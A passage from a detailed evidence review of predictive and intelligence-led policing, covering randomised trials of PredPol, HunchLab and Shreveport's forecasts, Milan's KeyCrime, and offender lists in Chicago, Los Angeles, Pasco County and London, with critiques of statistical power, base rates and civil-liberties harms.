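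*The Effects of Community-infused Problem-oriented Policing in Crime Hot Spots* (2024) reports on a newer trial at 102 hot spots in two cities on the American East Coast. Koper and colleagues surveyed thousands of people living or working in those places. They describe earlier research on residents' views as very limited and inconclusive. Their trial overlapped with the pandemic and the unrest over policing in 2020, so its results are harder to apply to ordinary years.

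David Weisburd and colleagues tested whether officers could police hot spots more respectfully without losing the effect on crime. Their trial, published in 2022, covered 120 hot spots in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. All received hot spots policing, but the officers assigned to half of them first took an intensive course in procedural justice, which means listening to people, treating them with respect and explaining decisions.

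The trained officers behaved more respectfully and made many fewer arrests. Residents were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force, though their view of the police's legitimacy did not change significantly. Recorded crime incidents were 14% lower than in the other hot spots, but calls from the public showed no significant difference. Officers who make fewer arrests also record fewer incidents, so part of the 14% difference may come from recording rather than from less crime. The trial is good evidence that respectful policing did not weaken crime control, but weaker evidence that it improved it.

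### What applies to patrols guided by forecasts

An offender who sees a police car doesn't know whether an analyst or an algorithm chose the street. So if officers spend as much time in a forecast box as they did in these hot spots, and the box has as much crime, it is reasonable to expect crime there to fall by about a tenth. The harms of unnecessary stops would carry over too.

The amount of patrol time often differs, though. Bogotá's streets received 77 extra minutes a day for eight months, while officers in Los Angeles patrolled PredPol's boxes only when they were free. The Essex patrols, which added about ten minutes a day, had no detectable effect.

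Problem-solving works poorly when police are given new target areas every shift. An officer may need weeks to find out why people keep fighting outside one bar and to persuade the owner to change the closing time. If software marked the same block for months, an ordinary crime map would probably have marked it too. Turchan and Braga (2024), in *The effects of hot spots policing on violence*, note that violence tends to stay concentrated in the same places for long periods.

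The displacement findings are harder to apply to daily forecasts, because offenders in the trials had months to learn which streets the police were watching. When the forecast boxes move every day, offenders might be less able to adapt, or the police might leave each street before anyone noticed them. The control places in these trials had routine policing, so a forecast that matched the trials' results would only have done as well as a hot spot map.

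## Do algorithmic forecasts reduce crime more than ordinary crime maps?

A trial of forecasting software tests whether the forecast picks better places than an ordinary map, whether officers go to those places, and whether their presence prevents crime there. If crime doesn't fall, any of the three may have failed.

Few studies have tested forecasts in actual policing, and the 2024 review by Youngsub Lee and colleagues found strong evidence in only six of its 161 studies. The main evidence on patrols comes from randomised trials in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, which each compared forecasts with a different alternative.

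### Shreveport: forecasts against hot spot maps

The most direct comparison took place in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. RAND, which evaluated it two years later, called it the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. The police department built its own model, which estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the coming month for each 400-by-400-foot square of a district. The estimates were based on past property crime, calls about disorder, juvenile arrests and the season. The map showed squares with a chance of 40% to 60% in orange and those above 60% in red.

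Four high-crime districts and two with medium crime took part, and half of each kind were randomly assigned to the forecast group. Both groups had overtime money for special operations, which are short bursts of extra patrol and enforcement. The forecast districts had to run these operations in the coloured squares, while the control districts ran them where recent crimes clustered on an ordinary map. The two groups were therefore meant to differ only in how they chose places.

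From June to December 2012, the forecast districts averaged 318 property crimes each, 40 fewer than in the same months of 2011. The control districts averaged 300, which was 24 fewer. The average drop was 16 crimes larger in the forecast districts, but the margin of error ran from roughly 120 fewer crimes to 90 more.

RAND calculated that the trial's statistical power was 0.1 to 0.3, when researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the drop. That is nearly three times the average effect of hot spots policing at the hot spots, and the control districts were doing hot spots policing too. The trial was therefore unlikely to detect any realistic advantage from the forecasts.

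The plan also depended on monthly meetings at which commanders would agree on what officers should do in the coloured squares. The meetings never happened, and the two commands in charge of the forecast districts went separate ways:

| | Command 1 (two districts) | Command 2 (one district) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol cars | Two officers each, free from ordinary calls | One officer each, also answering calls |
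| Main targets | Minor offences and suspicious behaviour, especially by people with serious records | Drugs, truancy and outstanding warrants |
| Supervision | A dedicated sergeant | A supervisor with other duties |
| Officer hours over seven months | 4,062 | 1,172 |

In the first four months, property crime in Command 1's districts fell by a statistically significant 35% compared with their control districts. Command 2's district showed no significant change. RAND gives several reasons to be cautious about the 35% figure. Its researchers ran 18 comparisons, so one could have been significant by chance, although this result remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. They chose the four-month period partly by examining how crime had followed officer hours during the trial. In the five years before the trial, crime in the two groups of districts had diverged by as much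 several times.

Officer hours then fell from 1,144 in August to 410 in September, and stayed more than 60% below their early level. Commanders blamed holidays, illness, injuries and the difficulty of finding volunteers for overtime. Crime in Command 1's districts stayed low in September and October, after most of the extra patrols had gone, which weakens the case that the forecasts worked while officers followed them. In November, crime was about 20% higher than a year earlier in the forecast districts and 22% lower in the control districts, which by then had greatly increased their own special operations against thefts of Christmas presents.

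Officers also learned little from the forecasts. RAND's researchers watched officers in Command 1 look at a new map and remark that they already knew where the hot spots were. The coloured squares on the maps changed so little that analysts began re-running the model monthly instead of weekly. From the third month, at officers' request, the analysts added recent crimes, calls and police stops to the maps, so the forecast group was partly using an ordinary crime map. Officers thought the real value was having time to question people and talk to residents.

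The forecast districts used 5,233 officer hours against 5,999 in the control districts, and RAND estimated that they cost 6% to 10% less after counting the analysts' extra work. This would favour forecasting if the two groups would otherwise have used the same number of hours, but the department had no earlier records to check this. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) recommends that future trials give both groups the same tactics and level of effort, and check how much the two kinds of map differ in where they send officers.

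### Los Angeles: forecasts against analysts

In Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues randomised days instead of districts. Between November 2011 and January 2013, PredPol's model and a crime analyst each marked 20 boxes per shift in three police divisions, and a random number decided which set officers received each day. The two kinds of map looked identical, and neither officers nor their supervisors knew which kind they had. Officers received the model's boxes on 249 of the 510 days and the analysts' on 261.

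This design addresses a weakness of the Shreveport trial, because the same officers patrolled the same neighbourhoods under both conditions. However, the effects of one day may carry over into the next. If a Monday patrol in one of the model's boxes deters a burglary on Tuesday, when officers are using the analyst's map, part of the model's effect is attributed to the analyst.

The model predicted where crimes would happen better than the analysts did. On days when officers used the model's boxes, 81 of 1,938 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles (4.2%) happened inside them. On days when they used the analysts' boxes, the figure was 44 of 2,015 (2.2%). In Kent, where the analyst relied on intelligence about prolific offenders, the model's boxes contained 99 of 1,191 crimes and the analyst's contained 65. The Kent test involved no patrols, so it could not measure whether the forecasts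 helped prevent crime.

But the Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from maps of the past seven days, following the latest crimes around the division, which is not the kind of map hot spots policing usually relies on. In the Southwest division, only 27% of an analyst's boxes were in the same place the next day and 3% after a month, compared with 97% and 62% of the model's. The model therefore behaved much like a hot spot map built from a long period of crime data.

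Mohler and colleagues also tested a simple map of the past seven days' crimes. In Southwest, it would have predicted 2.9% of crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst and 4.7% for the model. They did not report the same test for a map of the past year, which would have been a stronger comparison. They cite earlier studies on old records, one of them by Mohler, in which statistical models beat maps of long-term hot spots.

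### Where the 7.4% comes from

The trial's best-known result is that patrols guided by the model cut crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues did not get this figure by comparing the two kinds of day. They fitted a line relating the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes:

crimes that day = the division's usual level − b × minutes of patrol in the boxes

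On days with the model's boxes, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (b = 0.00098). Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each of the 20 boxes, or about 620 minutes in total, which works out to about 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. That is 7.4% of the 58.2 weekly crimes the fitted line predicts for a division with no patrols in the boxes.

The 7.4% is therefore relative to no patrols in the boxes, not to the analysts' patrols. On the analysts' days, b was 0.00047, which was not significantly different from zero. Mohler and colleagues stress that the model's effect was twice as large, but the two values of b differ by 0.00051, with a standard error of about 0.00067. That difference could easily be due to chance, even though only the model's effect was significant.

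Reverse causation is also a problem, because the researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers visited the boxes when they were free. On days with many crimes they had more calls to answer and less time for the boxes, so the line would slope downwards even if the patrols had no effect on crime. Mohler and colleagues themselves suggest that incoming calls determined how long officers could stay in a box.

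The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the number of crimes in the boxes. During the 117 days in Southwest when officers had the analyst's map, the model's boxes contained 46 crimes. Preventing 4.3 crimes a week there would mean preventing about 72 over the same number of days, more than all the crime in the boxes. On the days when officers did patrol them, the boxes contained 38 crimes, eight fewer. Most of the claimed effect would therefore have to come from outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues suggest this could happen because an offender who sees an officer may lie low for hours and avoid nearby streets too.

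The trial's published crime counts allow a simpler test, which compares all the crime in each division on the two kinds of day:

| Division | Crimes per day, model's boxes | Crimes per day, analyst's boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 5.58 (346 in 62 days) | 5.60 (347 in 62 days) |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 (611 in 70 days) | 8.93 (732 in 82 days) |
| Southwest | 8.38 (981 in 117 days) | 8.43 (986 in 117 days) |

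Crime was about 1% lower on days assigned to the model than on days assigned to the analysts, with a margin of error of around six percentage points either way. This comparison follows the random assignment, so differences in officers' free time can't bias it. The randomised part of the trial doesn't show that the model's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' did, though an advantage of 3% or 4% would fit the figures.

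Mohler and Brantingham, PredPol's founders, wrote the paper with co-authors who included two people who worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. They also projected that using the model across Los Angeles would save society $17.3 million a year, against $8.2 million for the analysts' boxes. Both figures are again relative to no patrol, and the difference between them depends on the uncertain gap in b.

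Official ratings have been generous. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, lists the software as "Promising" and describes the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, but the paper did not measure that. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of police research at George Mason University, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the software "effective". CEBCP records no evidence of an effect for Shreveport.

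### Philadelphia: three ways to patrol a forecast

In the Philadelphia experiment, Ratcliffe and colleagues assumed that the HunchLab software would do better than chance and tested what officers should do with its forecasts. The control districts had neither the software nor extra patrols, so the trial can't show whether HunchLab's boxes were better targets than those on an ordinary crime map.

The researchers sorted 20 police districts into five groups of four similar districts and randomly assigned the four districts in each group to different conditions. In the "awareness" districts, officers heard about the three forecast cells at roll call and visited them when they could. The marked-car districts added a police car, usually with two uniformed officers, that stayed in and around the cells instead of taking ordinary calls. The unmarked-car districts did the same with an unmarked car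 and officers who were often in plain clothes. The researchers repeated the random assignment between the summer phase, which covered property crime, and the winter phase, which covered violent crime.

Counting crimes in the three cells and the cells around them, the researchers found these differences from the control districts:

| Condition | Property crime | Violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
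| Awareness | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the marked cars and property crime, the p-value was 0.21, and the margin of error ran from 73% fewer crimes to 78% more. Judging by the control districts, a 31% fall would mean about four fewer crimes per district over the three months. Property crime was also about 40% lower in the eight hours after the marked cars had left, a possible sign that the benefit outlasted the patrols, but that result was not significant either, though it came close.

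The violent crime figures are even less certain, because the control districts' forecast areas had only 24 violent crimes, so a few incidents could turn a fall into a rise. Ratcliffe and colleagues had no theory for why patrols would increase violence.

Telling officers about the boxes, as in the awareness districts, is the cheapest way to use the software, and the trial gave no sign that it reduced crime. Even the dedicated cars were often elsewhere. Observers rode along on 101 shifts, and in the property phase there were only about three and a half hours of the eight when at least half of the cars were in their target areas. Officers left to make arrests, help colleagues or take breaks. Some thought that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, which would have prevented officers from catching offenders by surprise.

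The officers in the cars were reassigned from ordinary duties, so the cars did not add to the police budget. That may have slowed responses to calls elsewhere in the district, but the trial didn't measure this.

### Why small areas give trials little power

The marked cars appeared to have a much larger effect in the three forecast cells alone. The five control districts had 450 district-shifts (90 each), and at least one property crime occurred in the cells during 15 of them. In the marked-car districts the number was six, 60% lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

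Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, calculated what chance the trial had of detecting even a true fall of 60%. A standard formula gave a power of 0.14. A simulation, which repeatedly re-randomised real records from the trial and added an artificial effect, gave 0.25. The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015, which kept the police too busy to extend the property crime phase. Taylor and Ratcliffe therefore worked out whether a longer trial would have helped, along with other changes:

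| Design | Power, standard formula | Power, simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As run | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Marked cars in 15 districts, 5 controls | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| A city the size of London, with 23 districts in each group | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Forecast areas 5 times as large | 0.36 | over 0.99 |
| Forecast areas 10 times as large | 0.63 | over 0.99 |
| Forecast areas 15 times as large | 0.85 | over 0.99 |

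Doubling the experiment's length made no real difference, so the Pope's visit was not the problem. This is because the experiment randomly assigned whole districts, not individual shifts. If one district has more burglaries than another, watching both for another three months measures that difference better but doesn't remove it. More districts would help, but even a city the size of London would not have had enough.

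A fall in crime of a given proportion is easier to distinguish from chance in larger areas, because something happens there on, for example, 20% or 30% of shifts instead of 3%. But Taylor and Ratcliffe had to assume that crime would increase in proportion to area and that one car would have the same proportional effect in an area 15 times as large. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the software picks the worst cells first and a car covering more streets passes each one less often. With areas five times as large, though, they could still detect a 35% fall in the simulation.

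Sellers of forecasting software mainly promise precision, meaning one block for one shift, but a trial at that scale can hardly show that the product works. If police patrol larger areas, a trial can show an effect, but the forecast looks more like an ordinary hot spot map. Taylor and Ratcliffe add that more residents would then come under police scrutiny.

Comparing a forecast with a map is harder still, because both groups receive patrols. In the Los Angeles figures, the analysts' boxes held about 2% of a division's crime and the model's about 4%. If patrols prevent a tenth of the crime in any box, as in the average hot spots trial, the analysts' patrols would prevent 0.2% of the division's crime and the model's 0.4%. A trial would need nearly four million crimes on each side to detect that difference reliably. Even when a forecast is twice as accurate as its rival, the difference in total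 crime can be too small to measure, unless patrols also prevent a lot of crime outside the boxes.

### What forces could show from everyday use

Police in Los Angeles kept using PredPol for years after the trial. In March 2019 the department's inspector general, Mark Smith, reviewed the software along with other data-driven programmes and could not establish whether it had reduced crime, partly because the data on how much time officers had spent in the areas the software flagged were inconsistent. Without reliable patrol records, nobody could tell whether an area had little crime because of the police or because little would have happened there anyway. According to CrimeSolutions, the department no longer has a contract with the company.

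Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018 after about five years. A senior officer said that the software had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was harder to show that the force had used this information to reduce crime. The 2013 accuracy test had given Kent good evidence that the software could predict crime, but no evidence that using it would reduce crime.

Evaluations elsewhere in Europe have reached similarly cautious conclusions. In Germany, the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg studied a pilot in Baden-Württemberg of PRECOBS, which forecasts further burglaries near a recent one. The institute concluded that any effect on burglary was probably moderate and hard to separate from other influences. The Dutch police academy found no clear effect on burglary from the Crime Anticipation System, the national police's own forecasting program. Neither study assigned areas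 at random, so both are weaker evidence than the American trials.

### Milan: forecasting the next robbery in a series

The most favourable European result comes from KeyCrime, software that police in Milan used against robberies of shops, banks and other businesses. Mastrobuoni (2019) studied it in *Crime is Terribly Revealing*. Unlike PredPol patrols, which can succeed by deterring offenders, KeyCrime is meant to help police catch them. In the Bangkok Post's *Algorithms are our next weapon in fighting crime*, Mastrobuoni explains that the software uses victims' reports and security camera footage to link robberies that the same people appear to have committed. Police then try to anticipate where and when that group will strike next and arrest them.

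Milan offered an unusual chance to test forecasting software because it has two police forces with the same objectives, and only one of them had the software. The forces take turns covering different parts of the city, so which one handles a robbery depends largely on when and where it happens. Robbers have little reason to prefer one force to the other, so the comparison is close to a randomized one.

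Mastrobuoni found that the force with the software solved a larger share of its robberies. He also found that robbers' behaviour was predictable, which the software relies on. The city's robbery rate began to fall sharply when the police introduced the software, and he judged the benefits large compared with the costs.

The evidence on solving robberies is stronger than the evidence on preventing them. The first compares the two forces, which worked in the same city at the same time, so a change in the economy or in sentencing would have affected both. The second is a before-and-after comparison for one city, where something else may have changed at the same time. The two findings are consistent, though, because arresting people who would have robbed again should reduce robbery.

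Mastrobuoni also had links with the product. According to a case study for the REF, which assesses British university research, the police officer who founded KeyCrime approached him to do the research. His evaluation then guided the software's development and helped the founder leave the police in 2017 to run the company as a business. The case study still describes the work as an independent evaluation.

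The comparison force had no equivalent system, so the study measures the value of having KeyCrime, not its advantage over a good detective who compares the same robbery reports by hand. It also provides little evidence about burglary, because the software needs descriptions or pictures of the offender. Shopkeepers can often provide these after a robbery, but people who were out when their home was burgled usually can't.

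## Does intelligence-led policing of people and groups reduce crime?

KeyCrime helped police in Milan find robbers who were already committing a series of crimes. Many forces go further and keep lists of people they expect to offend, then watch, visit or arrest them. This follows the Audit Commission's 1993 argument that a small share of offenders commits much of the crime. To reduce crime this way, police have to pick the right people and then make them less likely to offend.

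Researchers have rarely tested either step. Khalfa and Hardyns looked for experiments on intelligence-led policing published since 2000 and found 38, 24 of them randomised trials. Nearly all tested police work in particular places. Only two used individuals as the unit of study, and only one evaluated a forecast of who would be involved in violence. None focused on repeat victims, although Ratcliffe's definition of intelligence-led policing includes them.

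Most of the 38 studies measured only whether crime fell. Few examined what the policing cost or how it affected the people policed. This gap matters more for lists of people than for patrols, because an error in the data can lead police to the wrong person. Khalfa and Hardyns warn that such an error can even result in a wrongful conviction.

Trials of individuals are also hard to run. If police warn one member of a gang and leave another as a control, the two will probably talk, so the warning may change the behaviour of both. The trial would then understate the warning's effect.

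### Philadelphia: officers who followed known offenders

Earlier evaluations in Washington and Phoenix found that special squads arrested more of the repeat offenders they targeted and that those offenders received longer sentences. Neither measured whether crime fell. The strongest evidence that targeting repeat offenders can reduce crime comes from the Philadelphia trial, which also found that problem-solving failed to reduce violence. *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* (Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2015) describes the trial in full.

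District commanders marked out 81 violent areas, each with about three miles of streets, and judged 27 suitable for foot patrol, 27 for problem-solving and 27 for offender-focused policing. The researchers randomly chose 20 areas in each group to receive the tactic and left the other seven as controls. The tactics started at different times from the summer of 2010 and ran for 12 to 24 weeks in each area.

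In the offender-focused areas, an intelligence analyst and a team of officers listed people with a history of violence whom they suspected of causing the area's current problems. The officers came from the districts' tactical squads and did not have to answer radio calls. They mostly kept the listed people under surveillance, but also patrolled aggressively, stopped to make small talk with them and served arrest warrants. Some districts showed photographs of the people on the list on television screens at roll call.

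Groff and colleagues estimated that violent crime was 42% lower than in the control areas, with a margin of error from 19% to 59%, and that violent felonies were 50% lower. Foot patrol had no significant effect. An earlier report on the same trial, *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania Smart Policing Initiative* (Ratcliffe, Groff and colleagues, 2013), gave smaller reductions of 22% and 31%, so the size of the effect depends on the analysis.

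The published crime counts raise further doubts. In the 90 days before the tactic began, the areas due to receive it averaged 13.4 violent crimes each and the control areas 14.0, or about one a week in both. The treated areas averaged 26.1 violent crimes while officers were using the tactic, which was for no more than 24 weeks in any area, so they still had at least one a week. The control areas averaged 37.1 over 36 weeks, also about one a week.

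The estimated 42% reduction comes from a model that adjusts for the time of year and each area's size. The treated areas were on average about twice as large as the control areas, so the same number of crimes gives them a much lower rate per square mile. Some of the estimated reduction may reflect the areas' size rather than the policing.

The trial was also small. Groff and colleagues calculated that it had only a 23% chance of detecting a 30% fall in violent crime from this tactic. A trial with so little statistical power usually reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the true reduction is probably smaller than the estimate. Groff and colleagues, however, argue that a significant result from such a weak test points to a large effect.

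They also reported that crime fell within about two blocks of the treated areas, a diffusion of benefits. That calculation is flawed because it compared crimes in the nearby blocks over 24 weeks or less with crimes in the control areas over 36 weeks, so crime near the treated areas would have appeared to fall even if nothing had changed.

Even if the whole reduction was real, we can't tell how much of it came from the list. The offender-focused teams were motivated officers with time to spare, while the problem-solving teams had to fit their work between radio calls. The trial also randomised areas and measured crime in them, so it doesn't show whether officers had listed the right people or what happened to them.

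The number of pedestrian and car stops did not change significantly, which supports Groff and colleagues' view that focusing on a few offenders spares everyone else. CrimeSolutions reports that residents felt no safer, but their opinion of the police did not get worse.

### Chicago: a score built from other people's deaths

Philadelphia's officers and analysts chose names by judgement, while Chicago's Strategic Subjects List used a formula written by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The formula used the fact that people whose associates have been killed face a higher risk of being killed themselves. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version of the list for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

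Suppose police arrest Andre and Ben together, and someone later murders Ben. Andre then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim. If police have also arrested Andre with Carl, Carl has a second-degree link. The program counted each person's links over the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the estimated risk more steeply with each extra link. For people with many links, the formula produced risks thousands of times higher than the general public's. The researchers did not trust figures that extreme, so they capped the score at "500+".

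The formula contained nothing else, so it did not count Andre's own violent offences. It estimated his chance of being murdered, not his chance of shooting anyone.

In March 2013 the police drew up a list of 426 people, based on the 20 highest scores in each of the 22 districts and everyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff changed some of the names using their own intelligence. The department treated the people on the list as "persons of interest" and told district commanders to act, but gave them little guidance on how.

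RAND's researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district. In seven districts, officers went looking for the listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to approach listed people if they happened to see them, and the other five combined the two approaches. One district sent a commander and someone from a non-profit organisation to warn people of the danger they were in and offer help. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at CompStat meetings, and in more than two-thirds nobody mentioned the list.

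### What happened to the people on the list

The department refused to randomise, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests, past contact with police and score. Weighting can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. If headquarters staff added someone because of a tip that he was about to retaliate for a shooting, the weighting would not account for it.

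Over the following year, officers were about 50% more likely to write up an encounter with the listed people than with similar people who were not on the list. The listed people were no less likely to be shot or murdered, but they were 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That last result is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. The researchers found little sign that the list had provoked violence. Chicago police suggested that the difference arose because detectives checked the list for suspects after shootings. If so, the list may have helped solve shootings, but it may also have drawn detectives towards people they already had on file. The study counted arrests, not convictions.

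The list did not reduce homicide in the city. Homicides fell by about four a month from April 2013, but the decline had begun before the list existed. When the researchers repeated the calculation with false starting dates as early as October 2012, they found a similar fall each time.

The list could also have prevented only a small share of the city's homicides. Three of the 426 people on it were murdered that year, or 0.7%, compared with 0.4% of the other people with links. Chicago had 405 homicides in the period, so saving all three would still have left 402.

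RAND's result is therefore strong evidence that this version of the list, used in this way, did not prevent shootings. It provides little evidence about what would happen if police offered serious help to the people at risk, because the only district that offered anything similar accounted for less than 5% of the list.

### From 426 names to 400,000

By the time RAND's evaluation came out, the police were using the fifth version of the model. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers that version and its successor. Both estimated a person's chance of being the victim or offender in a shooting within 18 months. Their inputs included the person's age at the latest arrest, how many times they had been shot or assaulted, and their arrests for violence and weapons. The fifth version also used drug arrests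 and gang membership.

The models scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, including people with no history of violence. In July 2018 that came to 399,412 people. The programme was supposed to find likely victims, but it gave no score to the many people who had been shot and never arrested, because the police had no identification number for victims.

Police used the scores for far more than their original purpose. They used them to choose people for warning visits, known as custom notifications, and commanders could use them as one of ten criteria for selecting repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers included the scores in arrest reports. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used them to pick people for targeted busts, and that the list included people they had never charged with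 a violent crime or illegal gun possession.

The inspector general found serious problems with how the police ran the programme:

- The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years kept his old score.
- Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died.
- Two commanders knew of no formal training. Another thought about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, when police had confirmed 16% as gang members.
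- Every officer could look up the scores. Police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff's office did, and prosecutors and the mayor's office sometimes received the scores too.
- The models treated an arrest as proof of a crime. Someone whose charges a court had dismissed could therefore receive a warning visit because of the arrest, and after a visit, prosecutors could charge that person more harshly for a later offence.

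Nobody had evaluated versions two to five. The department ended the programme in November 2019 after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants, and had never obtained the algorithm from the university that built it. The ACLU of Illinois responded that the police should never have used the models. The inspector general instead recommended better data, training and controls for any future programme.

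### The base-rate problem

Even a well-managed program with an accurate test would mostly flag people who will never shoot anyone, because so few people ever do. Suppose a city scores 100,000 people, 100 of whom will shoot someone in the next year, and the test is right 90% of the time both for people who will and for people who won't. It would flag 90 of the people who will shoot someone that year and 9,990 who won't.

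| | Will shoot someone | Will not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

In a population of 100,000 that includes 100 future shooters, a test that is right 90% of the time would catch 90 of them but also flag 9,990 people who will not shoot anyone. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags would be a future shooter. A test that was right 99% of the time would flag 99 shooters and 999 others, so about ten of every 11 people flagged would still be false positives.

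The share of correct flags rises if police start with a group whose members are more likely to shoot someone. Suppose they apply the 90% test to 1,000 people involved in gang feuds, 100 of whom will shoot someone. The test would flag 90 shooters and 90 others, so half the flags would be right. But it is hard to identify such a group without including everyone who lives near its members or is related to them.

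Modern models do better than Chicago's first list by concentrating on the people ranked at highest risk. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough To Help Prevent It* (Kapustin, Heller and Jelveh, 2023) used the police records of almost 644,000 people in Chicago. According to its abstract, quoted in MetaFilter's *All Correlations Are Bastards*, almost 13% of the 500 people at highest predicted risk (about 65 people) were shot within 18 months, 128 times the city's average rate. The model predicts who will be shot, so a high score doesn't justify treating someone as a suspect.

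Whether 435 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an outreach worker offers each person a job and a counsellor, a false alarm costs money and may even do some good. If police search their homes and stop them every week, they harm hundreds of people who would never have been involved in a shooting. Saunders and colleagues make the same point, and add that missing a future shooting also does harm.

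If the intervention prevented one in ten of the shootings it was aimed at, intervening with everyone flagged by the test in the table would prevent nine shootings for 10,080 interventions, or one for every 1,120 people. Using the list of 500 would prevent one for about every 77 people. That might well be worth paying for if the intervention is help, but it is much harder to defend if the intervention is surveillance.

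### Los Angeles: 12 names per area

Los Angeles police began Operation LASER in their Newton area in September 2011. It combined patrols in hot spots for gun crime with a list of "chronic offenders". Its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes a tumour without harming surrounding tissue.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) explains how analysts chose people for an area's list. They originally gave a person five points each for being in a gang, being on parole or probation, having ever been arrested with a handgun and having a violent crime on their record. Each "quality" contact with police in the previous two years added one point, so police attention could raise a person's score. The 12 people with the most points went on the list.

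Analysts then made a bulletin on each person, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. Each bulletin carried a notice warning officers that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin did not justify a stop. But a separate guide suggested that officers who saw a chronic offender "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go", if appropriate.

The inspectors visited eight areas and found that each ran the programme differently. Five chose some people on informal recommendations from officers, two did not use the points, and three included people with arrests only for property crime. Four sent letters urging people to stop offending and listing services that could help. Two did nothing after choosing the names, and another told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day. Being listed led to little or no police contact for most people,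 often because officers could not find them. The inspectors found the analysts careful and thought some local changes were sensible, but nobody at headquarters was checking who went on a list or why.

The consultants who had helped design LASER reported that homicides in Newton fell by 56% in a year, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and that violent crime fell by 19%. They compared Newton with 18 other areas, where violent crime did not fall significantly. A drop of 20 homicides is larger than chance usually produces, and the comparison rules out a citywide trend. A cause particular to Newton, such as the end of a gang feud, could still explain the drop, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the patrols. The programme had spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018, but the inspectors knew of no study of its effect outside Newton.

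The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, argued that such tools rely on data from racial profiling and make communities less safe, Courthouse News reports. The LAPD stopped using the chronic offender list in August 2018 and closed LASER the following year.

### Pasco County: visits until people moved away

The Pasco County Sheriff's Office in Florida called its programme "intelligence-led policing", but it was very different from Ratcliffe's model. From 2011 it used an algorithm to pick out residents, some of them children, as likely future offenders. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, deputies made thousands of visits to these people and their families, often at night. Former deputies described an order to keep pressuring targets until they moved away or sued.

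The Tampa Bay Times, which exposed the programme in 2020, found that the scores counted arrests even when prosecutors had dropped the charges. Deputies also looked for minor offences by other family members, and one mother was fined $2,500 for keeping chickens in her yard.

The sheriff credited the programme with a fall in burglary and theft. The newspaper compared Pasco with the largest police jurisdictions nearby and found similar falls in property crime there, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. This comparison does not support the sheriff's claim, though it is not a formal evaluation.

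In 2024 the sheriff's office settled a federal lawsuit by paying four residents $105,000, permanently ending the programme and admitting that it had violated their constitutional rights. The settlement also bars the office from running a similar programme.

### London: the Gangs Matrix

London's police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots across England. It used criminal records and police intelligence to score suspected gang members for violence, and rated them red, amber or green. Officers used it to decide whom to watch, arrest or refer for help, and shared it with other public bodies.

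Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the matrix held 3,806 people, about 40% of whom had a violence score of zero. Police could add people because of their friends or the music videos they shared. Later that year the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found serious breaches of the law. It also fined a London council £145,000 because staff had emailed an unredacted list of 203 names, and photographs of the list had reached gang members through Snapchat.

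The mayor's office's own review, published in December 2018, found that people tended to offend less and were less likely to become victims after police added them to the matrix. But the review had no proper control group. Police generally add someone after a bad period, so regression to the mean would explain some of the improvement. Young men also offend less as they get older, and people in prison can't offend on the street. The review concluded that the matrix was useful for managing the most violent people, so it recommended overhauling it rather than abolishing it.

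In 2022 the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST, represented by the civil liberties organisation Liberty, brought a legal challenge. The police settled in November. They accepted that the way they had run the matrix was unlawful because it breached the right to private life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people they had assessed as low risk. In 2024 they replaced the matrix with a new system for assessing violent offenders.

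### Offering help or keeping watch

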